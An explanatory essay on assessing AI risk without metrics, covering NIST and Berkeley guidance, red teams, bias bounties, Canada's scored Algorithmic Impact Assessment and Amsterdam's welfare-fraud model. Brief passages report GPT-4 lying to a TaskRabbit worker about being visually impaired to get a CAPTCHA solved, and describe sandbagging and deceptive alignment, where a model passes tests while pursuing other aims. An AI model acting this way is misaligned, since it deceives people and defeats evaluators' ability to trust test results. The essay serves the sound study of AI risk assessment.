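# Qualitative assessment of AI risk: impact assessments, bias bounties and red teams where metrics are not yet feasible

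## When AI risks are assessed without numbers

Qualitative assessment of AI risk means finding and judging possible harms from artificial intelligence through questions, expert judgement or open-ended search, without a validated metric. Companies do it before they release a model, and governments do it before they let an algorithm help decide who receives a benefit or who gets inspected. The main procedures are algorithmic impact assessments, rights impact assessments, bias bounties and red teams. Their counterparts outside AI are, respectively, environmental impact assessments, human rights reviews of mines or factories, the rewards that software firms pay for security bugs, and military exercises in which some officers play the enemy.

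### What a usable metric needs

Risk has two parts: how likely a harm is, and how severe it would be. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, follows this usage. Under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation records the likelihood and the magnitude of every impact it has identified. With a number for each part, a single figure follows:

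expected harm = probability of the event × harm if it happens

A one-in-ten chance of one death and a one-in-ten-million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. A society can absorb a single death but might need generations to recover from a million, and nobody can check a probability of one in ten million against experience. Assessing risk therefore takes some judgement even when there are numbers for both the probability and the deaths, and often there are not.

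A quantitative metric is a defined quantity, measured by a repeatable procedure, that represents a risk or a property of a system. One example is the share of legitimate emails that a spam filter discards. This quantity is clearly defined, and a second tester with the same labelled mail will get the same figure. It also measures the harm directly, because the harm is the loss of legitimate messages, and the mail provider handles enough messages every day to know how often this happens. A metric that lacks any of these properties can still be useful, but it no longer measures how large the risk is. NIST's *Measure*, a page of the Playbook of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, recommends checks on two of these properties. It suggests that organisations document their methods so that others can repeat the measurement, and that they assess "external validity", meaning whether a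 result from one context holds in another.

Banks have long managed risk by numbers, and they are now deploying AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools. But according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), there is no shared framework or language for describing, validating or benchmarking how reliable these agents are. Banks, vendors, assessors and regulators each use their own vocabulary, and a customer or a board has to rely on the deploying bank's description of itself. In April 2026 the US banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI.

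### Why the numbers are missing

Some harms have no past events to count. A mass-casualty biological attack carried out with an AI model's help has no series of earlier cases from which to compute a yearly rate. Even for smaller harms the record is thin. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to use public incident databases when they estimate likelihood, but such databases hold only what somebody noticed and chose to report. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information as future work. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence". A White House order of September 2026 directs federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial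 intelligence", as Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains.)

Harm can also depend on context. A correct answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller helps a nurse and endangers a person in crisis, so counting such answers does not measure harm. The developer of a general-purpose AI model will not know most of the contexts, because others can put the model to many uses the developer never specified. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that an agent's risk also changes whenever its underlying model, set of tools or access credentials change. More than 40 experts met at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in October 2025 to discuss this problem. Brookings's *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* describes their aim as closing the gap between what controlled benchmarks measure and what real deployment requires.

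Some capabilities have no metric because nobody anticipated them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators prompted a version of the model to gain power and become hard to shut down, and told it to get a worker from the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. They did not tell it to lie. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. There was no metric for lying to contractors, so people found this behavior by watching the model. Barrett and colleagues consider the objection that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models might have shown up partially in smaller ones under different metrics. They treat this as a reason to look earlier in development, though that helps less with a capability nobody has thought to test for.

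People may agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it does harm. According to a notice now above the text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House tasked NIST in July 2025 with removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A more accurate count of a chatbot's false statements would not settle whether the framework should cover misinformation.

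Tests also become less informative as models improve. Barrett and colleagues list MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 2020, among the benchmarks for general knowledge. Leading models have scored around 90% on it since 2024, so even a large gain in ability would barely raise their scores. New questions help for a while. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes one such effort, a platform announced in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. But new questions do not help when a model can tell a test from real use. Barrett and colleagues discuss this ability as situational awareness, alongside "sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose in a test of hazardous capabilities. A low score may then reflect either a weak model or a strong one that held back.

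### What NIST and Berkeley advise

NIST released its voluntary framework in January 2023, after several public drafts and workshops. It divides the work into four functions: setting policies and responsibilities ("govern"), identifying risks in their context ("map"), analyzing them ("measure"), and deciding what to do about them ("manage"). NIST explicitly allows quantitative, qualitative and mixed methods for the "measure" function, so the analysis need not produce a number.

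Two items in the NIST framework deal with risks that are hard to measure or go unmeasured. In Measure 1.1, NIST asks organisations to choose their methods starting with the most significant risks, and to properly document the risks they will not or cannot measure. In Measure 3.2, it asks them to consider ways of tracking risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques or for which metrics do not yet exist. In the Playbook, NIST also asks for a written justification of each decision not to measure. This is sensible, because outsiders need a stated reason to tell whether an organisation was unable to measure a risk or chose not to. However, documenting a risk does not assess it, so an organisation can satisfy Measure 1.1 while knowing nothing about the risks it lists.

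A profile from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further. It adapts NIST's framework for companies that build large general-purpose AI models, and version 1.1 dates from January 2025. Under Measure 1.1, Barrett and colleagues write that for many factors "it can be more appropriate to use qualitative assessment procedures", because quantitative metrics "might not be feasible or appropriate yet". Their examples are algorithmic impact assessments, human rights impact assessments, bug bounties, bias bounties and red teams. They also tell developers to keep tracking such risks and to revisit them.

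They also warn, "Do not ignore identified risks just because measurement would be difficult". This applies above all where the impact could be severe or catastrophic. A company can easily make this mistake if it ranks its risks by measured size, because an unmeasured risk then ends up at the bottom of the list, as if it had been measured at zero.

The profile uses thresholds to turn qualitative findings into decisions. Developers should decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and can define the threshold with numbers, qualitative characteristics or both. One example in the profile is a policy against deploying agents that are capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm and have a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways nobody can adequately prevent or detect. The developer still has to decide what "substantial" means. For models that might have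 unknown capabilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers use in other fields. An engineer can state a bridge's margin in tonnes, but without a scale, a margin can only mean stopping at an earlier warning sign. The profile also repeats NIST's rule that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until somebody can manage those risks sufficiently.

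### What makes an impact severe or catastrophic

A severe or catastrophic impact is harm that is very large in scale or irreversible, such as mass casualties or damage to a whole society. Barrett and colleagues want developers to weigh the magnitude of such impacts and not merely their likelihood. They list factors that could lead to them, and expect worse outcomes where several factors are present and interact. The main ones are:

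- bias that affects large numbers of people, or a large part of one group, in the same way;
- damage to public trust or to democratic processes, for example through mass manipulation with generated text and images;
- failures that strike several high-stakes fields at once, such as different parts of critical infrastructure;
- misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and other weapons;
- objectives that the developer specified badly, or that the model generalised in the wrong way;
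- direct physical harm, for instance through robots;
- disruption of the labour market and wider inequality;
- the ability to manipulate or deceive people into harmful actions;
- the ability of a system to improve itself by changing its own algorithms;
- agency, meaning that a system in effect chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and behaviour that adapts too fast for people to control;
- situational awareness.

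The list mixes outcomes, such as unemployment, with properties of a model, such as deception. This is untidy, but the properties give an assessor something to look for before any harm has happened.

The risks at the top of the list involve correlated failures, which an average failure rate does not reveal. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use their own triage software, and that each program fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. On an average day ten hospitals have a failure, and patients can go to the other 990. Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals rely on one shared model that also fails on 1% of days. The average is still ten failures a day, but no hospital has a failure on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

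Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer begin with a rating scale that includes criteria for "severe" and "catastrophic", and then consider a quantitative estimate, for instance in potential deaths or years of healthy life lost. They concede that such estimates have limits, but think the estimates can show which scenarios are orders of magnitude worse than others. Their profile has no formula for combining the factors into a score, though they say they may provide one in a future version.

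### Where the guidance stands at the end of 2026

NIST has been revising its framework since the White House requested it in 2025 and had published no new version by early December 2026. The agency's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and NIST will update the Playbook afterward. Measure 1.1 and Measure 3.2 therefore remain as NIST wrote them in 2023, and neither is among the topics the White House singled out. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

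Berkeley published a separate profile for AI agents, by Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues, in February 2026. *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a trade-press account from PPC Land, reports that they call for red-team experts who specialise in agents and for tests of several agents together, since an agent that looks safe alone may contribute to harm when it interacts with others. They also describe many techniques for measuring risk as underdeveloped, particularly for emergent behaviour, long-term harms and deceptive alignment, in which a model passes its evaluations while pursuing other aims. The case for using red teams where measurement is weak therefore extends to agents. It is less clear whether the case for impact assessments and bounties does too, because PPC Land's summary of the measurement advice covers benchmarks, red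 teams and security tests but mentions neither.

The agent profile adds a way to act without a measurement. Where people cannot see well enough into an agent's reasoning, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and confining it with restricted access, close monitoring and a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it should not be able to affect the outside world. Assessors then need to work out what the agent could do from inside the sandbox, which is somewhat easier than working out what it is disposed to do but still requires testing.

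### The procedures

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or review of how an automated system may affect people, usually carried out before deployment. Staff describe the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects and the ways to appeal against it, and the answers determine which safeguards the organisation must add. The process makes staff consider the setting in which the system will be used, which a test of the software alone would miss. Its weakness is that the people who fill in the form often want the project to go ahead.

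A rights impact assessment organises the same kind of inquiry around human or fundamental rights. Barrett and colleagues group articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and ask, for each group, how the system could affect the rights it covers, such as people's ability to express opinions, practise a religion, assemble or earn a decent living. Considering each right in turn makes it harder to overlook a harm that no user has complained about.

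A bias bounty is a contest or standing offer that pays outsiders to find and document unfair behaviour in an AI system. The idea comes from the bug bounty, in which a company rewards people who report security flaws. People can usually prove a security flaw by breaking in, but a bias bounty needs judges to decide whether a finding is unfair and how serious it is, so the dispute about values comes up again when they award prizes.

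A red team is a group of people, sometimes aided by software, who look for harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities. Barrett and colleagues give the most detailed instructions for red-teaming. They recommend that red teams test an early version of the model and then the final one, since later training can introduce new weaknesses. If the developer plans to let the public download the model, they say the team should also check whether further training removes the safeguards. They cite a recommendation by the AI developer Anthropic that subject experts and language-model experts together spend more than 100 hours on each field of risk. They also suggest using software to generate test cases, as DeepMind did when it used one language model to probe another, Gopher.

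### Discovery and estimation

All four procedures are better at discovering that a failure exists than at estimating how often it occurs, because one reproducible example is enough to prove that a failure exists, while estimating its rate requires a defined population of uses and a representative sample from it.

Suppose testers draw *n* conversations at random from ordinary use, and each has a probability *p* of going wrong. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* for small *p*. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would still allow 30,000 failures daily. The testers would need about three million conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one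 in a million.

Red teams test where they expect a system to fail, so they may find in an afternoon what a random sample of thousands of inputs would miss. For the same reason, their success rate does not show how often the system will fail in public use. If 50 of a team's 500 attacks work, the 10% rate applies only to those attackers and the attacks they chose. Ordinary users may encounter the failure far less often, and determined criminals with more time may cause it more often.

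A search that finds no failures is even harder to interpret, because its value depends on coverage, the share of a system's possible failures that the assessment had a real chance of finding. Nobody can list all the possible failures of a general-purpose AI model, so nobody can compute that share. Barrett and colleagues repeat a warning by Anderljung and colleagues that shallow audits and shallow red teaming can give false assurance.

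How much it matters that the failure rate is unknown depends on the decision. A developer who sees a model produce a working route to a biological weapon doesn't need to know how often this happens before holding back the release. But a city choosing between an algorithm and its human caseworkers needs to know which makes unfair decisions more often, since both make some.

### When judgements become scores

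The line between qualitative and quantitative assessment is not firm. Assessors commonly turn their judgements into ratings such as low, medium and high, or red, amber and green. NIST's Playbook, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, gives the colours as an example of a qualitative scale. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are, so doing arithmetic with them causes problems.

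Suppose a reviewer rates two systems on privacy risk and safety risk, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, and adds the ratings. System A gets medium on both and scores 4. System B gets low on privacy and high on safety, and also scores 4. Counting high as 10 is just as defensible if a high safety risk means that people may die, and System B would then score 11 while A would still score 4. The reviewer's opinion of the systems hasn't changed, so the gap comes entirely from the choice of numbers. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms adds up points in this way, and risk matrices, which combine a rating for likelihood with one for severity, have the same problem.

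Quantitative assessments also depend on judgement. For a benchmark to report "2% harmful answers", someone has to define "harmful", pick the questions and grade the borderline cases. The percentage is repeatable once those choices are fixed, but it may still not track any harm in the world. NIST wants organisations to keep re-examining, throughout a system's life, whether it does.

Managers still have good reasons to want numbers. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces draft guidance, open for comment until 7 December, to help organisations quantify technology risks, including AI risks, and express them in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. This works well for laptop theft, because an insurer can supply the rate. When a risk has no past events, the dollar figure is an expert's opinion, and an executive who sees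 only the figure cannot tell that it rests on less evidence than the figure for laptop theft.

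## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Before a Canadian federal department lets software help decide who gets a visa or a benefit, its staff must fill in an online form called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). They answer 106 questions, the form adds up the points, and the total puts the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines whether outside experts must review the system and whether a human must make the final decision.

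The points stand in for measurements that nobody has. A system still in design has no error rate yet, and there is no agreed unit for the harm to someone who misses a parent's funeral because a visa came late. The score is ordinal, so a system with 90 points is not necessarily twice as worrying as one with 45.

### Origins in environmental and privacy assessment

Impact assessment began with the environment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe how a project such as a dam or highway would affect its surroundings before they went ahead. Many other countries copied the idea, and privacy officials adapted it to personal data. In a privacy impact assessment, a department sets out what information a new programme will collect, why, and how the department will protect it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and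 Accountability*, call the algorithmic version an emergent form of accountability for organisations that build and deploy automated decision-support systems.

Canada's AIA is still linked to privacy impact assessments, since departments consult their privacy officials before publishing an AIA and earn points for having done a privacy impact assessment. Unlike an environmental impact statement, which is mostly prose, Canada's questionnaire scores the answers, so two departments that give the same answers get the same duties. Officials started drafting a white paper on AI in 2016 and launched the policy behind the AIA in March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

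### Who must complete it, and when

That policy is the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the staff of the cabinet committee that sets rules for running the federal government. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They must complete an AIA for any system that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that could affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person, whether a Canadian, a foreigner abroad or a federal employee. The requirement covers systems that they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, or have significantly modified since.

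A system can need an AIA even when an official stays in charge. Software that only summarizes an application for an officer needs one, as does a résumé filter that picks candidates for interview. The requirement applies whatever the technology, so hand-written rules count if they replace someone's judgement. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, where the regulation clearly requires it, does not count.

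The Canada Revenue Agency, which deals with nearly every adult in the country, is exempt from the directive because of the law that created the agency. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, national security systems and pure research, though the government encourages departments to follow it as far as they can when they use national security systems for administrative decisions.

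A department completes the AIA at the start of design and again shortly before the system goes live, to check that the answers match what it built. It publishes the second version in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. After that, it must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

### The questions and the levels

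The current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or steps to reduce the risk, according to a May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An older version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

| Area | Questions now | Maximum points now | Maximum points before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
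| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **126** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | 44 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | **46** |

The questions about data carry more points than the questions about what the system may do to people, as they did in the old form. This weighting may be reasonable for a privacy officer, since personal data from many sources creates many ways for things to go wrong, but it means that a system can score high because of how it handles data.

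The raw score, after a possible deduction for mitigation, becomes a percentage of 169, and the percentage gives the level.

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum | Outside experts | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | None required | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide |
| III | High | 51–75% | At least one | A human must decide |
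| IV | Very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must decide |

The requirements increase most between Level II and Level III. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study of AI agents, notes that at Levels III and IV, the top two, the directive requires human involvement at specific points in the process and a human final decision. The Secretariat also suggests that departments at these levels show reviewers their contingency plans for system failure. At Level II, under the rules before a June 2025 update, a department had to publish an expert review or a plain-language summary of it, analyse how the system affects people by gender and other characteristics, tell clients about the system, and explain any refusal to the person concerned. Departments have some duties at every level, such as consulting lawyers, testing and monitoring outcomes, and offering people a way to challenge decisions.

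Departments choose their own reviewers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) calls for experts with at least five years' relevant experience, or equivalent education, and suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Reviewers should first check the AIA's answers against the evidence, and wait until the department has resolved any discrepancy before continuing. This check is the main protection against a department scoring its own project too favourably, but systems that score Level I don't get a reviewer.

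### How the deduction works

Mitigation affects the score through a single threshold:

- if the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw score;
- if it is 80% or more, the current score is the raw score minus 15%.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15% reduction. A system with a raw score of 90, which is 53% of 169, is at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its current score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. With 61 points, its score remains 90 and it stays at Level III. That one point, which a department can earn by answering yes to one more question, determines whether a human must make the final decision. Having 61 points has the same effect on the score as having none, and points above 62 don't reduce it further.

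The deduction lowers a system's level only when its raw score is just above a boundary. To drop from Level III to Level II, a system needs a raw score between roughly 51% and 59% of the maximum, because reducing a score of 59% by 15% leaves about 50%. A system with the maximum raw score would still be at 85% after the deduction, so good paperwork cannot move the riskiest systems out of Level IV.

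Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which runs the federal payroll, designed an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay problems, many of them caused by a payroll system called Phoenix. PSPC's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 46. PSPC used the older form, which had a maximum of 46 mitigation points, so 37 was the lowest score that met the 80% threshold for the 15% deduction. The deduction gives 54 × 0.85 = 45.9, which rounds to the published 46. It did not change PSPC's duties, because both the raw score (43% of the 126 available points) and the current score (37%) fall in Level II.

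PSPC published every answer with its points, so anyone can see where the 54 came from. The questions about data account for 31 of them. Connecting to other IT systems scored four points, and analysing images and videos scored another four. The answers about effects on rights, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment scored six in total. Two of those six risk points were for a benefit. PSPC rated the effect on health and well-being "moderate" because, it said, the assistant would reduce stress and make the staff's work more satisfying.

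PSPC also answered no when asked whether clients would have a recourse process for challenging a decision. *Assembling Accountability* (2023), from the research institute Data & Society, lists "Harms and Redress" among ten components for judging any impact assessment, and the Canadian government requires recourse at every level. The answer earned PSPC no points, but the project still passed the 80% mark. The assistant was a prototype running on synthetic data, though, and the government exempts systems that never affect a real client.

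### What happens to unknown answers

The Secretariat says a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for the risk questions, because an unknown risk gets the lowest available score.

Suppose the team behind the 90-point system does not yet know whether the system will draw on several data sources or connect to other IT systems. On PSPC's form those two answers were worth four points each. Without them the raw score is 82, or 49%, which puts the system in Level II without any mitigation. The team now has lighter duties than a team that found out the answers, only because it knows less about its system.

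Barrett and colleagues, in the Berkeley profile, warn developers against ignoring a risk because it is hard to measure, which is roughly what the Canadian instruction leads departments to do. The effect is greatest in early design, when teams know least. The second AIA should correct much of it, because by then a department knows where its data come from. But some things will still be unknown at launch, such as how a decision will affect people the department has never consulted. Peer reviewers can challenge a low answer, but only if the other answers already put the system at Level II or above.

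The Secretariat could have told departments to choose the highest score when in doubt. Early assessments would then have been too high, and some teams would have prepared for duties that never applied to them, but they would also have had a reason to resolve their doubts. The actual instruction was already in the older version of the form, and officials kept it in 2026.

### Sorting visa applications

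Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more AIAs than any other federal body. Its best-known AIA covers software that sorts applications for temporary resident visas, which most tourists, business travellers and visiting relatives need if they come from countries without a visa exemption. IRCC began piloting the software in 2018 on online applications from China, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022 the department extended it to all applications from outside Canada.

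IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the software picks out routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and sorts the rest by complexity. The software approves routine applicants as eligible without an officer. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible, on grounds such as security, and makes the final decision. When it announced the expansion, IRCC (2022) stressed that the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

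IRCC rated the system Level II. It answered "little to no impact" to the question about rights and freedoms, on the grounds that the software only sorts, automates only favourable findings and follows immigration law. This reasoning is sensible if the question is about the software, but on PSPC's form the question is about the impact of *the decision*, and a refused visa can keep a family apart. IRCC could reply that foreigners have no general right to visit Canada. Either way, the answer hardly affected the score. On PSPC's form, "little to no impact" on rights added one point and a "moderate" impact on health added two, so if the rights question used the same scale, answering "moderate" would have added only one more point.

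The National Research Council, a federal research agency, conducted the outside review. Its reviewers called the modelling approach "excellent, simple and clear" and liked its use of decision trees, which sort cases through a series of explicit yes-or-no tests. They endorsed retraining the models every three months and suggested trying more complex models such as neural networks. IRCC declined that suggestion for a defensible reason, which was that such models would be harder to explain. However, the review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive requires. The reviewers could not have checked IRCC's answers to the questionnaire, which it had not yet written. They mostly examined the statistics, not how officers use the results.

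The public had little time to object. The Open Government Portal lists the assessment's release date as 21 January 2022, and the department announced the expansion three days later.

### What applicants wrote online

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessment and the review with what applicants had written on Reddit. The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five forums about immigration to Canada and used software to sort them into 42 groups by topic. They then closely read the roughly 160 posts, about 5% of the total, in the three groups that dealt specifically with temporary resident visas.

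Many posts came from people trying to work out why an officer had refused them, or how much money in the bank would be enough. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, although he had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars. Others compared waiting times. A pregnant woman needed her parents' help before her due date, but her family had already been refused once. She wondered whether to apply again now or wait until the following year. Das and colleagues argue that impact assessments like this one pay too little attention to time as a source of harm, and that a "moderate", reversible impact does not describe what these applicants went through. They also found that IRCC had withheld many of the supporting documents, so outsiders could not check its claims about bias testing.

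The posts show that waiting and not knowing can hurt people in ways the rights answer leaves out. They cannot show how common such cases are, because people with smooth applications have less reason to post and the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the posts do not represent public opinion.

It is also impossible to tell from the posts whether the software caused the harm. Applicants rarely mentioned algorithms and couldn't know which group the software had put them in. Human officers made all the refusals, and long waits may come from staff shortages or a surge in applications. The software might have shortened the wait for complicated cases if officers spent the time they saved on them, or lengthened it if officers cleared the easy cases first. IRCC can't settle this with a questionnaire or a collection of posts, but it could leave a random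 sample of applications unsorted and compare their waiting times and refusal rates, by nationality, with those of sorted applications.

The visa system's rating was also common. In late 2023 a member of Parliament asked for the results of every AIA, and IRCC's written reply, *CIMM* (2023), lists seven. They cover spouses, privately sponsored refugees, work permits and Ukrainians fleeing the war, among others, and IRCC had rated all seven Level II. The department added that nobody had found it in breach of the directive. The systems may be alike, since several of them sort applications or approve only easy ones. But giving the same rating to systems for visitors and refugees does little to help anyone decide which system to examine first.

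### The government's case, and the count so far

Officials at the Treasury Board Secretariat defend the AIA as a way to match the strictness of the rules to the risk. Dawn Hall, who advises on it, made this argument to Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Without a score, Canada would have to impose the same duties on every system or negotiate them case by case. In Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Hall's colleague Benoit Deshaies concedes that the assessments vary in quality but says they have improved. IT departments often wrote the early ones alone, and Deshaies thinks they get better when lawyers and subject experts contribute. Hall and Deshaies help run the programme, so their view is not independent, but they are also the ones who have seen the drafts.

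Publishing the assessments has clearly helped immigration lawyers. Kaye describes IRCC's assessments as the main public source on the software that affects the clients of William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia who has criticised the AIA process. IRCC also published its analysis by gender and other characteristics alongside one assessment, on work permits for young people. Tao and other lawyers learned from that analysis that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the software categorises applicants. They had asked for such analyses before, with little success.

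The government has also fixed some gaps that critics found. In 2021 The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* reported on a draft internal review of the directive, which then covered only decisions about members of the public. The 2023 amendments extended it to government staff, and officials added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. In June 2025 they added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more room for written explanations. The extra room is welcome because Das and colleagues had counted only nine risk questions in the visa assessment that called for a long written answer. The revisions left the 80% threshold in place.

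Departments had completed only two assessments when The Logic reported on the review. By August 2024, Kaye had counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from IRCC. Later ones on the Open Government Portal include assessments of facial recognition for passports, dated August 2025, and study permit extensions, dated November 2025.

These numbers are small compared with the government's use of AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first federal AI register, from November 2025, and found 409 systems at 42 institutions. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading because the register includes early experiments and office tools that need no AIA, while the AIA also covers rule-based software that isn't usually considered AI. To find out how many departments have skipped a required assessment, someone would have to decide whether each system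 in the register supports an administrative decision.

### Whether the questions shape the answers

A questionnaire can only draw attention to the harms its writers thought of. Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University tested how strongly this affects the people who fill one in (*Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, 2023). In March 2023, they divided 38 students into teams of three or four and gave each student a role: machine learning scientist, product manager or user representative. Each team received one of two imaginary products, a general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviews job candidates. Each team also received one of three real questionnaires, from the Canadian government, Microsoft or the US Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal IT chiefs. The students listed their main concerns before and after the exercise, which took place in a single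 80-minute class.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent. Their new concerns often reflected the questions on the form they had used. Microsoft's form had a question about stereotyping, and five students who used it named stereotyping afterwards, while nobody who used the other two forms did. Only the American form had a question about children under 18, and several students who used it began to worry about children. Some students also raised harms that nobody had listed beforehand, including lost jobs.

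This evidence is early and fairly weak. Each form had only about a dozen users, and members of a team talked to one another, so five similar answers may come from one or two conversations. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no group that discussed the product without a form, so some of the new concerns may come from spending an hour on the subject. Time spent is a weaker explanation for the differences between forms, which are the more interesting result. If those differences also appear among civil servants, adding or dropping a question changes which harms a department notices as well as its score.

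The experiment could not show whether any of the forms helps people find the right harms, because the products were imaginary and had no actual failures. To measure coverage directly, researchers would have to give experienced staff a real system with known flaws and count how many they find with each form.

Some students could not tell how their answers on the Canadian form turned into points. One noticed that the form awards points for having a procedure but does not specify what the procedure must contain, so a department can write its own and still earn them. The students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot had the most trouble, because the form requires a stated use and the chatbot could be used for almost anything.

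## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and rights impact assessments

Like Canadian departments, which score a system before it affects anyone, Amsterdam reviewed Smart Check in advance. The model picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city tried it on real applicants in 2023, and stopped the project after the trial went badly. Amsterdam also gave journalists the model's code and test results, so outsiders can compare the reviews' predictions with what happened.

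### Why the city wanted a model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The figures appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

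The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. In one internal document, the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million each year. Officials also knew that such projects could go badly wrong. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

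### How Smart Check scored applicants

The model used 15 data points about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff can see what raised a score. The model could not reject anyone, but an application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it deserved an investigation.

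The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using investigators' judgements of which cases had been "investigation-worthy" in place of a direct measurement of fraud or error, which nobody had. It admitted that those judgements were open to interpretation. According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the sample was also lopsided, since more than half of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work.

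### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all reviewed and approved the project, but the Participation Council did not approve it. This committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others represents the people the model would score. City staff first presented the plan to the committee in the autumn of 2021.

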